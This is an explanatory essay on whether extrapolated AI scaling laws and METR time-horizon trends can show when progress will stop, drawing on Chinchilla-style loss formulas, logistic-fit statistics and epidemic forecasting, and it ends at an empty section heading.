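# Can Extrapolating AI Scaling Curves Show What Would Make Them Stop?

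## What scaling curves record, and the objection to extrapolating them

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People often forecast their progress by plotting past results, fitting a simple formula to the points and extrapolating, which means extending the formula beyond the range of the data. Critics object that such a curve shows that progress has continued but not why, so nobody can tell from it what would stop progress.

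Forecasters use two kinds of curve. A scaling law relates a model's error to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the amount of text it trained on, or its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP). A capability trend plots some measure of what AI systems can do against calendar time. Both look like straight lines when plotted on suitable axes, so it is easy to treat them as one phenomenon.

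### A scaling law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one). For each model they measured the loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Where text was plentiful and only the size of the model held it back, the loss followed

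$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant that depends on how one cuts text into tokens. This is a power law: multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion, and so the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The small exponent makes for slow going. Halving the loss through parameters alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The same paper gives laws of the same form for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training compute, with an exponent of 0.050, at which halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

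A pure power law heads towards zero, and loss on real text cannot get there, because even a perfect predictor would sometimes guess the next word wrong. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data but wrote that the trends had to level off eventually, for this reason. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla, put the limit into the formula:

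$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and the predicted loss approaches a floor, $E$. The paper interprets $E$ as the entropy of natural text, meaning the inherent unpredictability of language.

### A time horizon plotted against release date

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a single scale for both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025, so they used the time a skilled person needs to complete a task.

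They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. AI agents (a model plus software that lets it run commands) then tried each task about eight times. For each agent the researchers fitted the chance of success to the length of the task:

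$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

In this formula, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half at zero. Predicted success is therefore 50% when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they manage. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always solved about a third of the tasks of around that length, never solved another third, and was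 inconsistent on the rest. The human times are based on people with little background knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on that chart is an exponential,

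$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

where $t$ is now calendar time, $h_0$ is the starting value and $T$ is the doubling time, about seven months in the 2025 paper. An exponential looks straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic; a power law needs both.

Equal steps up this chart differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This means the horizon can double steadily without steady progress in overcoming whatever makes tasks hard.

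### The curve that bends

The usual alternative to an exponential is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

$K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the inflection point, the moment at which the curve stops accelerating and begins to slow. At $t_0$ the curve has reached half its ceiling. (METR's calculation of a single agent's horizon uses a logistic curve as well, but there it describes success against task length and has nothing to do with a slowdown over the years.)

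Early on, the two shapes look similar, because the logistic falls short of the matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is 1%, and at 10% it is 10%. In January 2026 METR (2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. Much of that error is common to all the models, so the slope of the line is more certain than any single point on it, but a dip of 10% would still be easy to miss. METR says it does not fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown and because, with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data yield "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

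### The objection, step by step

Nobody in this dispute thinks that an exponential can go on for ever. The objection is narrower. It holds that the trendline itself contains no clue that a plateau is near, above all when growth stops suddenly instead of tapering off, as it did with processor clock speeds and the speed of aircraft. As an argument it runs:

1. The data behind the curve cover a limited range of scale or of time.
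2. The conditions that sustained the curve held throughout that range. There was more text to train on, for instance, and more hardware to buy, and somebody was willing to pay for both.
3. The data therefore include no case in which one of those conditions failed, and do not show what happens when one does.

One can accept this without being a sceptic about AI. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) advises that extrapolation should be local, because a fitted line can stay accurate across several orders of magnitude and then fail at a new bottleneck. Zhao's examples of bottlenecks are a shortage of high-quality data, a change in the length of text a model handles at once, hardware that becomes limited by memory speed, and a benchmark that rewards a different kind of behaviour.

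The objection is weaker where researchers have deliberately broken the conditions behind a curve, because it assumes those conditions held throughout. Kaplan and colleagues trained some of their models on too little data, saw diminishing returns, and then fitted a joint formula for model size and data that covers those cases too. Their results therefore show what happened when one condition failed. The objection still applies to whatever they did not vary, and to scales far above the ones they tried. METR's trend line has no comparable test, because nobody can rerun the years from 2019 to 2025 with half the investment.

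The objection also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that a curve can never show where it will stop, is false, because a logistic curve well past its inflection point is visibly slowing, and a scaling law measured close to its floor bends away from the straight line. The weak version is that a curve shows little about its own end without outside knowledge, and the people who fit the curves mostly seem to agree. The expectation in the 2020 scaling paper that loss would level off was based on a fact about language, since the plotted points showed no sign of it. Kwa and colleagues projected that an AI system would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They added that most of their uncertainty lies outside the fit and is not included in this interval, because it comes from possible changes in the trend and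 from whether their tasks resemble real work.

### Whether, where and what

This debate mixes three questions that can be separated: whether the curve will stop within the range that matters, where it will stop, and what would stop it.

OpenAI's model o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, roughly eight doublings short of one month. A forecaster who cared only about the one-month milestone needed to know whether the trend would last for eight doublings. If it would, it made no difference whether the ceiling was a thousand hours or a hundred thousand. The loss curve, by contrast, must flatten because text has entropy, but the level at which it will flatten is uncertain. Similarly, an engineer might know that a shortage of electricity would end a trend without knowing the year.

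Many bad arguments about scaling curves confuse when a curve will stop with what would stop it. Some people conclude that a stop is close because the curve does not identify what would cause one, while others conclude that the cause is unimportant because the curve has not stopped yet. Neither conclusion follows. It is true that no exponential lasts forever, but this does little to settle the dispute, which is usually about the next few doublings.

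It is becoming hard to measure even whether METR's trend continues. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a working month is a little more than three doublings beyond that. If future measurements level off, the cause could be the tasks rather than the models.

### The calendar causes nothing

A scaling law relates loss to an input that developers can change, such as training compute, so a developer can buy more compute and check whether the loss falls as the formula predicts. A capability trend instead plots capability against the date, and the passage of time does not itself cause the improvement. The improvement comes from spending, chips, data, algorithms and training methods, which happened to grow or get better over the same period.

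Suppose the time horizon follows a power law in one input, and that input quadruples every year. The horizon then grows exponentially, say with a doubling time of seven months. If the input's growth drops to a factor of 1.5 a year, the doubling time increases to about two years. (The numbers are made up, but the effect does not depend on them.) The power law has not changed, and developers are moving along it more slowly. But the trend against time now has a break in it, and the points plotted before the change would have shown no sign of it.

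Scaling laws predict loss, a model's error in predicting the next token, which hardly anyone outside a laboratory cares about. To forecast abilities, we also need to know how loss relates to performance on tasks. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on the tasks that matter, and noted that smooth improvement can hide qualitative changes. The capability trend measures something closer to what people want to know, but without the control over causes that scaling laws offer.

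*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) finds METR's line unusually informative and takes the clarity of the trend as a sign of "measuring something real". But people who take the line seriously are as dissatisfied as its critics that the chart exposes no deeper mechanism. A mechanism would give an independent check on the trend and a way to ask when it might change.

The half-life in that paper's title is a first step towards one. Suppose an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each unit of a task's length. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, which is the agent's 50% time horizon. When the risk is small, doubling the horizon amounts to halving the risk. Explaining why horizons keep doubling therefore means explaining why the failure rate keeps halving, and there are candidate explanations for that. One is that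 developers keep training on exponentially growing amounts of relevant data. If so, a forecaster can watch the supply of data and expect the line to become less steep once that supply grows more slowly. This explanation is uncertain, but if it proved wrong, forecasters would learn something about what drives the trend, which they can't learn from the date alone.

### Accuracy without explanation

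The first reply to this objection is that a forecast can be accurate without an explanation. This is fair, and there is evidence for it.

In one of the analyses behind *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the largest runs used $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The researchers extrapolated to nearly 200 times that much compute, the amount used to train Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Their analyses together implied that the best model for that compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one with 70 billion, and it beat Gopher on the great majority of tests. This shows that Gopher was too big for its budget, but not that 70 billion was exactly right. METR reported that models released during 2025 also kept to the historical rate of increase on its own line.

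*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula predicts loss in runs larger than those used to fit it, and found that the formula's shortcomings grew as the gap in compute widened. The formula can therefore be a good guide to dividing a compute budget even if it is mediocre at predicting the loss from a much larger one.

A run of successful predictions shows that the chosen curve shape fit the range where it was tested, and that the conditions behind the curve held over that range or something replaced those that failed, but it does not identify the conditions. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of AI coding agents, fits METR's trend to earlier models, checks it against later ones, and then states that such a check "cannot validate the future path".

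A streak does count for more if conditions changed during it, and this is probably the defenders' best argument. Around 2024, developers began to rely more on training that rewards models for completing tasks, and on letting models compute for longer before answering. METR's trend continued and, if anything, steepened. That is some evidence that a trend can survive a change in what drives it, and it counts against the premise that the same conditions held throughout. But this is only one such change, and Kwa and colleagues allow that the newer training may have been a one-time boost, in which case growth would slow once the easy gains were gone. A forecaster interested in the next doubling or two can reasonably put weight on the streak, but it doesn't show which shortage or decision would end it.

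## Statistics: can data show a ceiling before it is reached?

A run of successful predictions does not identify what would end a trend, but a forecaster might settle for less than a cause. Growth that tapers off begins to slow before it reaches its ceiling, so good enough data should reveal the slowdown in advance. How far in advance depends on how large the bend is compared with the error in the measurements. (A trend that stops abruptly, as some training curves have done, gives no such warning.)

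### The size of the bend

Long before its inflection point $t_0$, a logistic curve with ceiling $K$ and early growth rate $r$ is almost identical to the exponential

$$x(t) = K e^{r(t-t_0)}$$

Dividing the logistic $y$ by this exponential gives

$$\frac{y}{x} = \frac{1}{1+e^{r(t-t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{y}{K}$$

and therefore $y = x(1 - y/K)$, which is why the gap below the exponential equals the share of the ceiling already reached, and comes to 50% at the inflection point. The growth rate shrinks by the same factor, $1 - y/K$, so at 10% of the ceiling a doubling time of seven months has become 7.8 months.

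Most of the curve's bend comes late. The system is at only 6% of its ceiling four of the original doubling times before the inflection point, 11% at three, 20% at two and 33% at one.

The algebra also explains why early data contain so little information about the ceiling. They fix the growth rate and the height of the exponential, which is $K e^{-rt_0}$. If we double $K$ and move $t_0$ one doubling time later, that product does not change. The two curves differ only through the factor $1 - y/K$, which is close to 1 for both until late on. A fitting program given the early points can therefore change $K$ and $t_0$ together with almost no effect on the fit, so small errors in the data determine which values it returns.

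### What one time horizon could reveal

METR's January 2026 figure for GPT-5, 214 minutes with an interval from 117 to 480, makes this concrete. The upper end of the interval is 2.24 times the central estimate. Suppose, generously, that we know the early exponential exactly, and that we measure one new model with the same relative error. The measurement contradicts the exponential only if even the upper end of its interval falls below it:

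$$2.24 \times (1 - y/K) < 1$$

This requires $y/K$ to be above 0.55, so a single measurement of this quality could reveal a bend only after the system had passed both its inflection point and half its ceiling.

The table below shows what GPT-5's horizon would look like under different ceilings. Nobody knows whether time horizons have a ceiling, so these ceilings are only examples. The last column assumes an original doubling time of seven months.

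| Assumed ceiling | Share reached at 214 minutes, which is also the gap below the exponential | Time left before the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 45% | 2 months |
| 16 hours | 22% | 13 months |
| 40 hours | 9% | 23 months |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 2% | 39 months |

Even the 45% gap in the first row would not have shown up in this one figure. A ceiling of a working month would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting the automation of research, but it would have changed GPT-5's result by only 2%.

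Taking more measurements helps, but slowly. If the errors are independent, averaging $n$ measurements divides the error (here on a logarithmic scale) by $\sqrt{n}$. The bend would be detectable at 33% of the ceiling with four models at the same point on the curve, at 18% with sixteen, and at 8% with about a hundred.

METR's errors are correlated across models, which mostly helps, because errors common to all the models don't change the slope. A bend could therefore be detectable somewhat earlier than these figures suggest. But some errors affect only part of the series. For example, if the human times for the longest tasks are wrong, the estimates for the strongest models are affected most, which can create an apparent bend or hide a real one.

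A worse problem is that nobody knows the early exponential exactly. Forecasters estimate it from the same data, so much of the bend shows up as a longer doubling time rather than as a departure from the fitted line. Suppose a quantity initially doubles every seven months, and it is measured without error five times, seven months apart, with the last measurement exactly at the inflection point. An exponential fitted to these points misses none of them by more than about 8%, but its doubling time is nine months instead of seven. Extended by another 21 months, it reaches three times the true value and 2.7 times the ceiling.

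A longer series makes this harder to miss, because the older points establish the original slope. METR's series goes back to 2019. The older points only help if that slope was constant, and anyone who fits both shapes to the series has to decide whether it was.

### Fitting a ceiling to part of a curve

The ceiling is even harder to locate than the bend is to detect. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Modis (1994) reported simulations he ran with Alain Debecker to measure the error in fitted ceilings. They fitted logistic curves to simulated data about 35,000 times, varying the error on each point and the length of the history. Because the data were simulated, they could compare each fitted ceiling with the true one, which is impossible for a trend still under way. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range and each point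 is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence.

*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the result slightly differently, as 40,000 fits and an error of 20% at 95% confidence, but the discrepancy makes little difference here. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its range, so the rule applies to a trend that can at most double again. The rule also requires measurements several times more precise than METR's. It assumes that the curve is logistic, since the study tested how well a ceiling can be recovered, not whether one exists.

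The errors also lean in one direction. According to Modis, who had by then fitted logistic curves for 22 years at two or three a day, fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data permit, and noisier data make this worse. To compensate he would run several fits with different weights on the points and keep the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. (He replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is true, and also a fair indication of how wide the expected error is.)

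Modis presents the bias as an observation from practice. Wagenvoort (2026) studied it formally in an Oxford doctoral thesis on forecasting technological change, and found that standard techniques underestimate the ceiling and that the bias can persist even when 30% of the curve has been observed. If an S-curve fitted to AI progress shows a plateau just ahead, there is reason for some scepticism, because standard fitting methods tend to produce nearby plateaus whether or not one is there.

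### Epidemics, where the mechanism is known

Knowing why a curve grows might let us calculate when it will stop. Epidemics are a good test of this idea because nobody disputes how they work. Infected people infect others until too few contacts lead to new infections.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely*, forecast, studied the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Their model sorts people into those who can catch the disease, those in confinement, those who are infected, and those who have recovered or died. People enter confinement at a rate $q$ and leave it, or defy it, at a rate $p$. If each infected person would infect $R_0$ others without any confinement, then under a lasting lockdown that number settles at

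$$R_0 \cdot \frac{p}{p+q}$$

If a disease's reproduction number falls below 1, infections peak and decline. If it falls but stays above 1, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again at a lower rate, until the disease begins to run out of people to infect. The curve bends in both cases, and the two can look the same during the bend.

The researchers fitted the model to official figures up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. The model matched the past data well, and it forecast a 26% chance that the measures would bring infections to a peak and a 74% chance that they would only slow the growth. Infections peaked around 18 April. This does not make the forecast wrong, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and that decision could not have been predicted from the curve.

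Spanish data that spring were poor, so Castro and colleagues also fitted their model to the growing phase of an artificial epidemic, which they had generated from the model itself with no noise and nothing missing. The possible futures still spread out widely. They had chosen parameter values at which confinement clearly fails, with each case causing about two more, yet the fit left a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. Adding more data did not reliably narrow the range. The range is wide because exponential growth turns a small uncertainty in a rate into a large one in the outcome.

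Chance adds to the difficulty. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* treats infection as a random process and finds that, even when the underlying rates are known exactly, the final size of an outbreak remains highly uncertain unless controls are extremely effective.

In practice, forecasters recognise turning points after they happen. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of SARS in Toronto, found that its method could detect the three turning points 5 to 10 days late. The last one came on 24 May. With data up to the 25th, the model estimated that the second phase would end at 223 cases. Four days later the estimate was 271, and it settled near 249 only in early June. That correction was fast, but Toronto's health authorities had a new count every day. New frontier models arrive much more slowly, so collecting a similar number of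 data points would take far longer.

The epidemic figures do not apply to AI progress, but in both cases a slowdown need not lead to a ceiling. If the inputs to a capability trend began to grow more slowly, the trend would bend in the same way without levelling off. Castro and colleagues point out that a logistic curve cannot represent this, because saturation is built into its formula. Fitting one to such a bend will therefore give an estimate of a ceiling that does not exist.

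### A formula with an end in it

Scaling laws for loss look like an exception, since the Chinchilla formula, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, includes a limit, the floor $E$. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants in the Chinchilla paper in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the study in 2024 to correct minor errors in the fitting procedure, and got different values. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives both sets. The last three rows of the table show what each set implies for the Chinchilla model itself, which had 70 billion parameters and, given its compute budget, about 1.4 trillion training tokens.

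| | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $\alpha$ | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| $B$ and $\beta$ | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Floor $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Improvement left above the floor | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Extra compute needed to halve what is left | about 88 times | about 49 times |

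The two floors differ by only 0.12, but the 2024 refit cuts the distance left to the floor, which is what matters to a developer, by nearly a third. It also predicts that this distance shrinks faster as compute grows. With roughly fifty times Chinchilla's compute, used well, the 2022 formula predicts a loss below the 2024 formula's floor, so the two cannot both be right.

A loss of 1.693 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.817 to choosing among 6.2. A floor depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so it is hard to tell which estimate is better from the losses of other models trained on other text.

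The floor was also far below the observed losses. Under the two fits, the best achievable loss at $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, the size of the largest runs in one of the original analyses, was 0.5 and 0.4 above their respective floors. Estimating $E$ from there is an extrapolation, though a safer one than estimating the ceiling of a capability trend, because researchers could vary model size and data separately and measure how each affected the loss.

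The floor in the formula is a modeling choice, and Kaplan and colleagues did not include one in their formula. Pearce and Song found that this omission, together with small models and a different way of counting parameters, explains why the two studies disagreed about how loss falls with compute. Over a limited range, a curve with a floor can look like a straight line with a slightly different slope, as the bending time-horizon series did above.

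Adding a term for saturation does not remove all the ambiguity, either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, note that a flat stretch in a scaling curve may mean that performance has saturated or that a sharp improvement is still to come. They wanted to measure the uncertainty in their extrapolations, so they trained a neural network on artificial scaling curves, some with as many as three breaks, to predict a range of possibilities for the rest of a curve from its first part.

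They then had to choose which continuations of a curve to train the network to predict. If the visible part of a curve was falling, they never trained the network to predict a later break, arguing that "almost anything could happen" and that allowing for it would make the predictions uselessly vague. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it means that the network's error bands on a steadily falling curve don't account for a break that comes without warning, which is the event that critics of extrapolation worry about.

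### Why a floor in loss is not a ceiling on ability

Even if we knew the floor exactly, it would be a mistake to treat it as the point where AI systems stop getting more useful.

Loss is an average over every token in the text, and most of the unavoidable part comes from choices that no model could predict, however capable, such as the name a novelist gives a minor character. The tokens that depend on a difficult skill may be rare. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 10% to 99%, the average loss falls by only 0.0002, though the model has gone from useless to good for anyone who needs that calculation. Even the smaller of the two estimates of how far Chinchilla's loss could still fall, 0.16, leaves room for several hundred improvements of that size.

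A model at the floor would also be more able than the people who wrote the text. For example, if a document gives a very large number and then its prime factors, the author may have started with the factors and multiplied them. A perfect predictor is given the number first, so it has to find the factors. Reaching the floor would therefore take abilities that no human writer has. This is a reason to doubt that any real system will reach it, but hardly a reason to think that the floor would limit models to modest abilities.

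Developers also no longer rely only on training models to predict text. They reward models for completing tasks in order to lower the failure rate on those tasks, and the unpredictability of English prose sets no minimum for that rate. An agent's time horizon can keep doubling as long as its failure rate keeps halving, regardless of its loss.

Loss can also keep falling while the abilities people want stop improving, if the remaining gains are in predicting tokens nobody cares about. A forecaster can use the floor to predict when loss must stop falling, but not when those abilities will stop improving, which could be before or after loss reaches the floor.

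### Information from outside the curve

Forecasters do better when they know something about the limit from a source other than the curve. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilized only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes carry Zika, and their numbers in Brazil fall to a low level from May each year, so even without the case counts, the turning point had probably come before May 2016. When the researchers fixed its date in advance, the estimates improved, and the nearer the assumed date was to the true one, the closer the estimates came to the final figure.

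Forecasts of renewable energy can use another kind of outside information, the record of countries that are further along. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) tested forecasting methods on past data and found that indicators of a country's growth phase gave better forecasts than the parameters of fitted S-curves. It also found that peak growth in the leading countries gives a reliable upper bound for expansion worldwide. Frontier AI has no equivalent, because there is no country ten years ahead to compare it with.

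Even Modis, who makes these forecasts for a living and has more faith in logistic curves than most people, wants this kind of support. He holds that a forecaster needs good reasons to expect an S-curve, preferably an identifiable, limited resource that something is competing for. He also holds that the forecast applies only while events are of the same types as those in the historical window. A competitor's new product would not invalidate the forecast if competitors launched products throughout that period, but a nuclear war would. This is close to the critics' premise about unchanged conditions.

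His example of Microsoft shows how much can depend on such judgements. One can fit an S-curve to the company's quarterly revenue or to its cumulative revenue since founding. Quarterly revenue is appropriate if the company will last, and cumulative revenue if it is temporary, like a single product. The two forecasts differ dramatically, and the revenue figures do not determine which is right.

Even a precise estimate of a limit would not show what causes it. The Chinchilla paper plausibly interprets $E$ as the entropy of text, but the fit defines $E$ only as the error that remains however many parameters and tokens one adds. If a flaw in the training method added 0.05 to every model's error, whatever its size, the fit would include that 0.05 in $E$, and more data from the same kind of run would only make the estimate of the total more precise. Developers might fix such a flaw by the next model,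 but they can't reduce the entropy of text. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the method and see whether $E$ changes.

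## Training experiments: where scaling laws contradicted themselves or broke

Scaling laws come from experiments, so anyone with enough hardware can rerun them under different conditions. These experiments have also produced the best counterexample to the claim that a scaling curve gives no information about how it will end. In 2020, researchers found that two laws from the same paper contradict each other when extended far enough. At least one had to fail, and the researchers could calculate roughly where.

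### Two laws that cross

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one law for compute and another for data. In the compute law, the loss of the best model that can be trained with compute $C$ falls as $C^{-0.050}$. In the data law, the lowest loss that large models reach when trained on only $D$ tokens falls as $D^{-0.095}$.

Comparing the two requires knowing how much text the best model for each budget reads. By their estimates, most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model, while the amount of text should grow only as $C^{0.26}$. Substituting this into the data law gives

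$$L \propto (C^{0.26})^{-0.095} \approx C^{-0.025}$$

which the paper rounds to $C^{-0.03}$. A model that reads each token once cannot do better than its text allows, so this second line is a lower limit on the loss. The compute law starts above the limit but falls about twice as fast, and eventually it drops below.

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, so the total is $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.) A model at that point would have about $10^{12}$ parameters, be trained on about $10^{12}$ tokens, and reach a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. (Nats are the units of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) With a hundred times more compute, the constants in the paper's appendix give a predicted loss of 1.33, but the amount of text used in such a run would allow a loss no lower than 1.49.

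They warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper's two versions of the formula for data use differ by less than a factor of two at this scale, yet one puts the crossing at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days and the other at about $10^5$. The lines that cross have such similar slopes that a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way.

Even so, the researchers got a real warning from the curves alone. No single curve showed a problem, which appeared only when they derived two predictions of the same quantity and compared them. The predictions crossed at a model with several hundred times more parameters than the largest one they had trained.

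They offered two interpretations. The more obvious one was that the laws break down at or before the crossing. The other, which they called a conjecture, was that Transformers (the design behind most large language models) reach their best possible performance there, having extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, the entropy of language would be roughly 1.7 nats.

### Which trend was wrong

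In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found the same conflict in models that generate small images. They pointed out that it is unavoidable, because power laws are straight lines on logarithmic axes and two straight lines with different slopes must meet. They also narrowed the fault to three fitted trends: loss against compute, loss against data, and the best model size against compute.

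The researchers guessed that the fault lay in optimisation, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A small model does not learn everything it could from one pass through its text. As models grew, they wasted less, and their learning curves moved closer to the data law. If that continued, models would eventually learn everything they could from one pass, and the compute curve would then bend and follow the data law. Henighan and colleagues called this a plausible hypothesis and wrote that they did not know the answer. If they had been right, progress would have slowed for good, because with half the exponent, the same proportional cut in loss takes twice as many doublings of compute.

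The trend for model size was the one that turned out to be wrong, though researchers had some reason to trust it. Its exponent was near 0.7 for text, images, video and mathematics, and such wide agreement looked like a general law.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should each grow roughly as $C^{0.5}$, where $C$ is training compute. Under the 2020 exponents, the best use of a thousandfold increase in compute is a model about 155 times larger, trained on about 6 times as much text. Under the 2022 exponents, both should grow about 32 times.

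If text grows as $C^{0.5}$, the old data law gives a limit that falls as $C^{-0.0475}$. The compute law's exponent is almost the same, at 0.050, so the two lines are nearly parallel and cross only at much higher compute. The 2022 formula removes the contradiction because it adds separate terms for model size and data to a floor. A finite model's loss is therefore always higher than the floor plus the data term, which is the loss an infinitely large model would reach on the same text. When developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, the two terms also shrink at the same rate.

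Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, had caused the error in the 2020 estimate. Developers usually lower the rate as training goes on, and the 2020 study had used one schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on a large collection of web text. The exponent describes how fast the best model size grows with compute, and $R^2$ measures how well a straight line fits the points, where 1 is a perfect fit.

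| Step | Exponent | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.997 |

(The 2020 study had itself found 0.88 from its raw results and reduced this to 0.73 with a correction for how it had grouped the data during training.)

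Lowering the learning rate made little difference, and the final step reached 0.5 without it, so the suspicion was mostly mistaken. A better example of what went wrong is the warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. In the 2020 study, it lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. The best amount of training text for some small models was less than that, but they had to be trained on more to complete the warmup. This made the best amount look larger than it was at small budgets, so it seemed to grow more slowly as budgets increased.

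The other errors were also worst in small models. Leaving out the last layer understates the computation by about 10% in the study's larger models and about 90% in its smallest. Each error would shrink as models grew, but together the errors in small models tilted the line that researchers extrapolated to larger ones.

Pearce and Song reached a similar diagnosis through simulation. They assumed the 2022 formula was correct and used it to simulate models of the sizes in the 2020 study. Like that study, they left the parameters that convert tokens into numbers out of the count. The simulated data gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula implies 0.46 to 0.51 when all parameters are counted. With the partial count, the relation is not a power law, but a power law fits it well enough over that range of sizes.

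The wrong exponent had a slightly higher $R^2$ than the right one, so a good fit doesn't show that an exponent is correct. Agreement across text, images, video and mathematics didn't rule out the error either, because it came partly from using the same methods. According to Porian and colleagues, the image and video study shared two of the flaws, the miscounted computation and the long warmup.

One of the three 2022 estimates also needed correcting. Fitting the loss formula directly gave an exponent of 0.46, but the corrected constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) imply 0.51, which agrees with the other two estimates.

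Gopher and Chinchilla each used about two thirds of the compute at the predicted crossing. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, somewhat more than predicted for the crossing, but had only about a fourteenth of the predicted parameters. Developers have since passed the crossing's level of compute many times over, and language models have kept improving. Someone who adopted the bolder conjecture in 2020 would have wrongly predicted a ceiling, or a permanent slowdown if they had blamed optimisation instead. The recipe for dividing compute between parameters and text was wrong, and correcting it made training more efficient.

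The curves therefore showed that at least one trend had to fail, and roughly when, which refutes the strong version of the objection. But they did not show which trend would fail, and the different possibilities had opposite implications for progress. This supports the weak version.

### A formula with breaks in it

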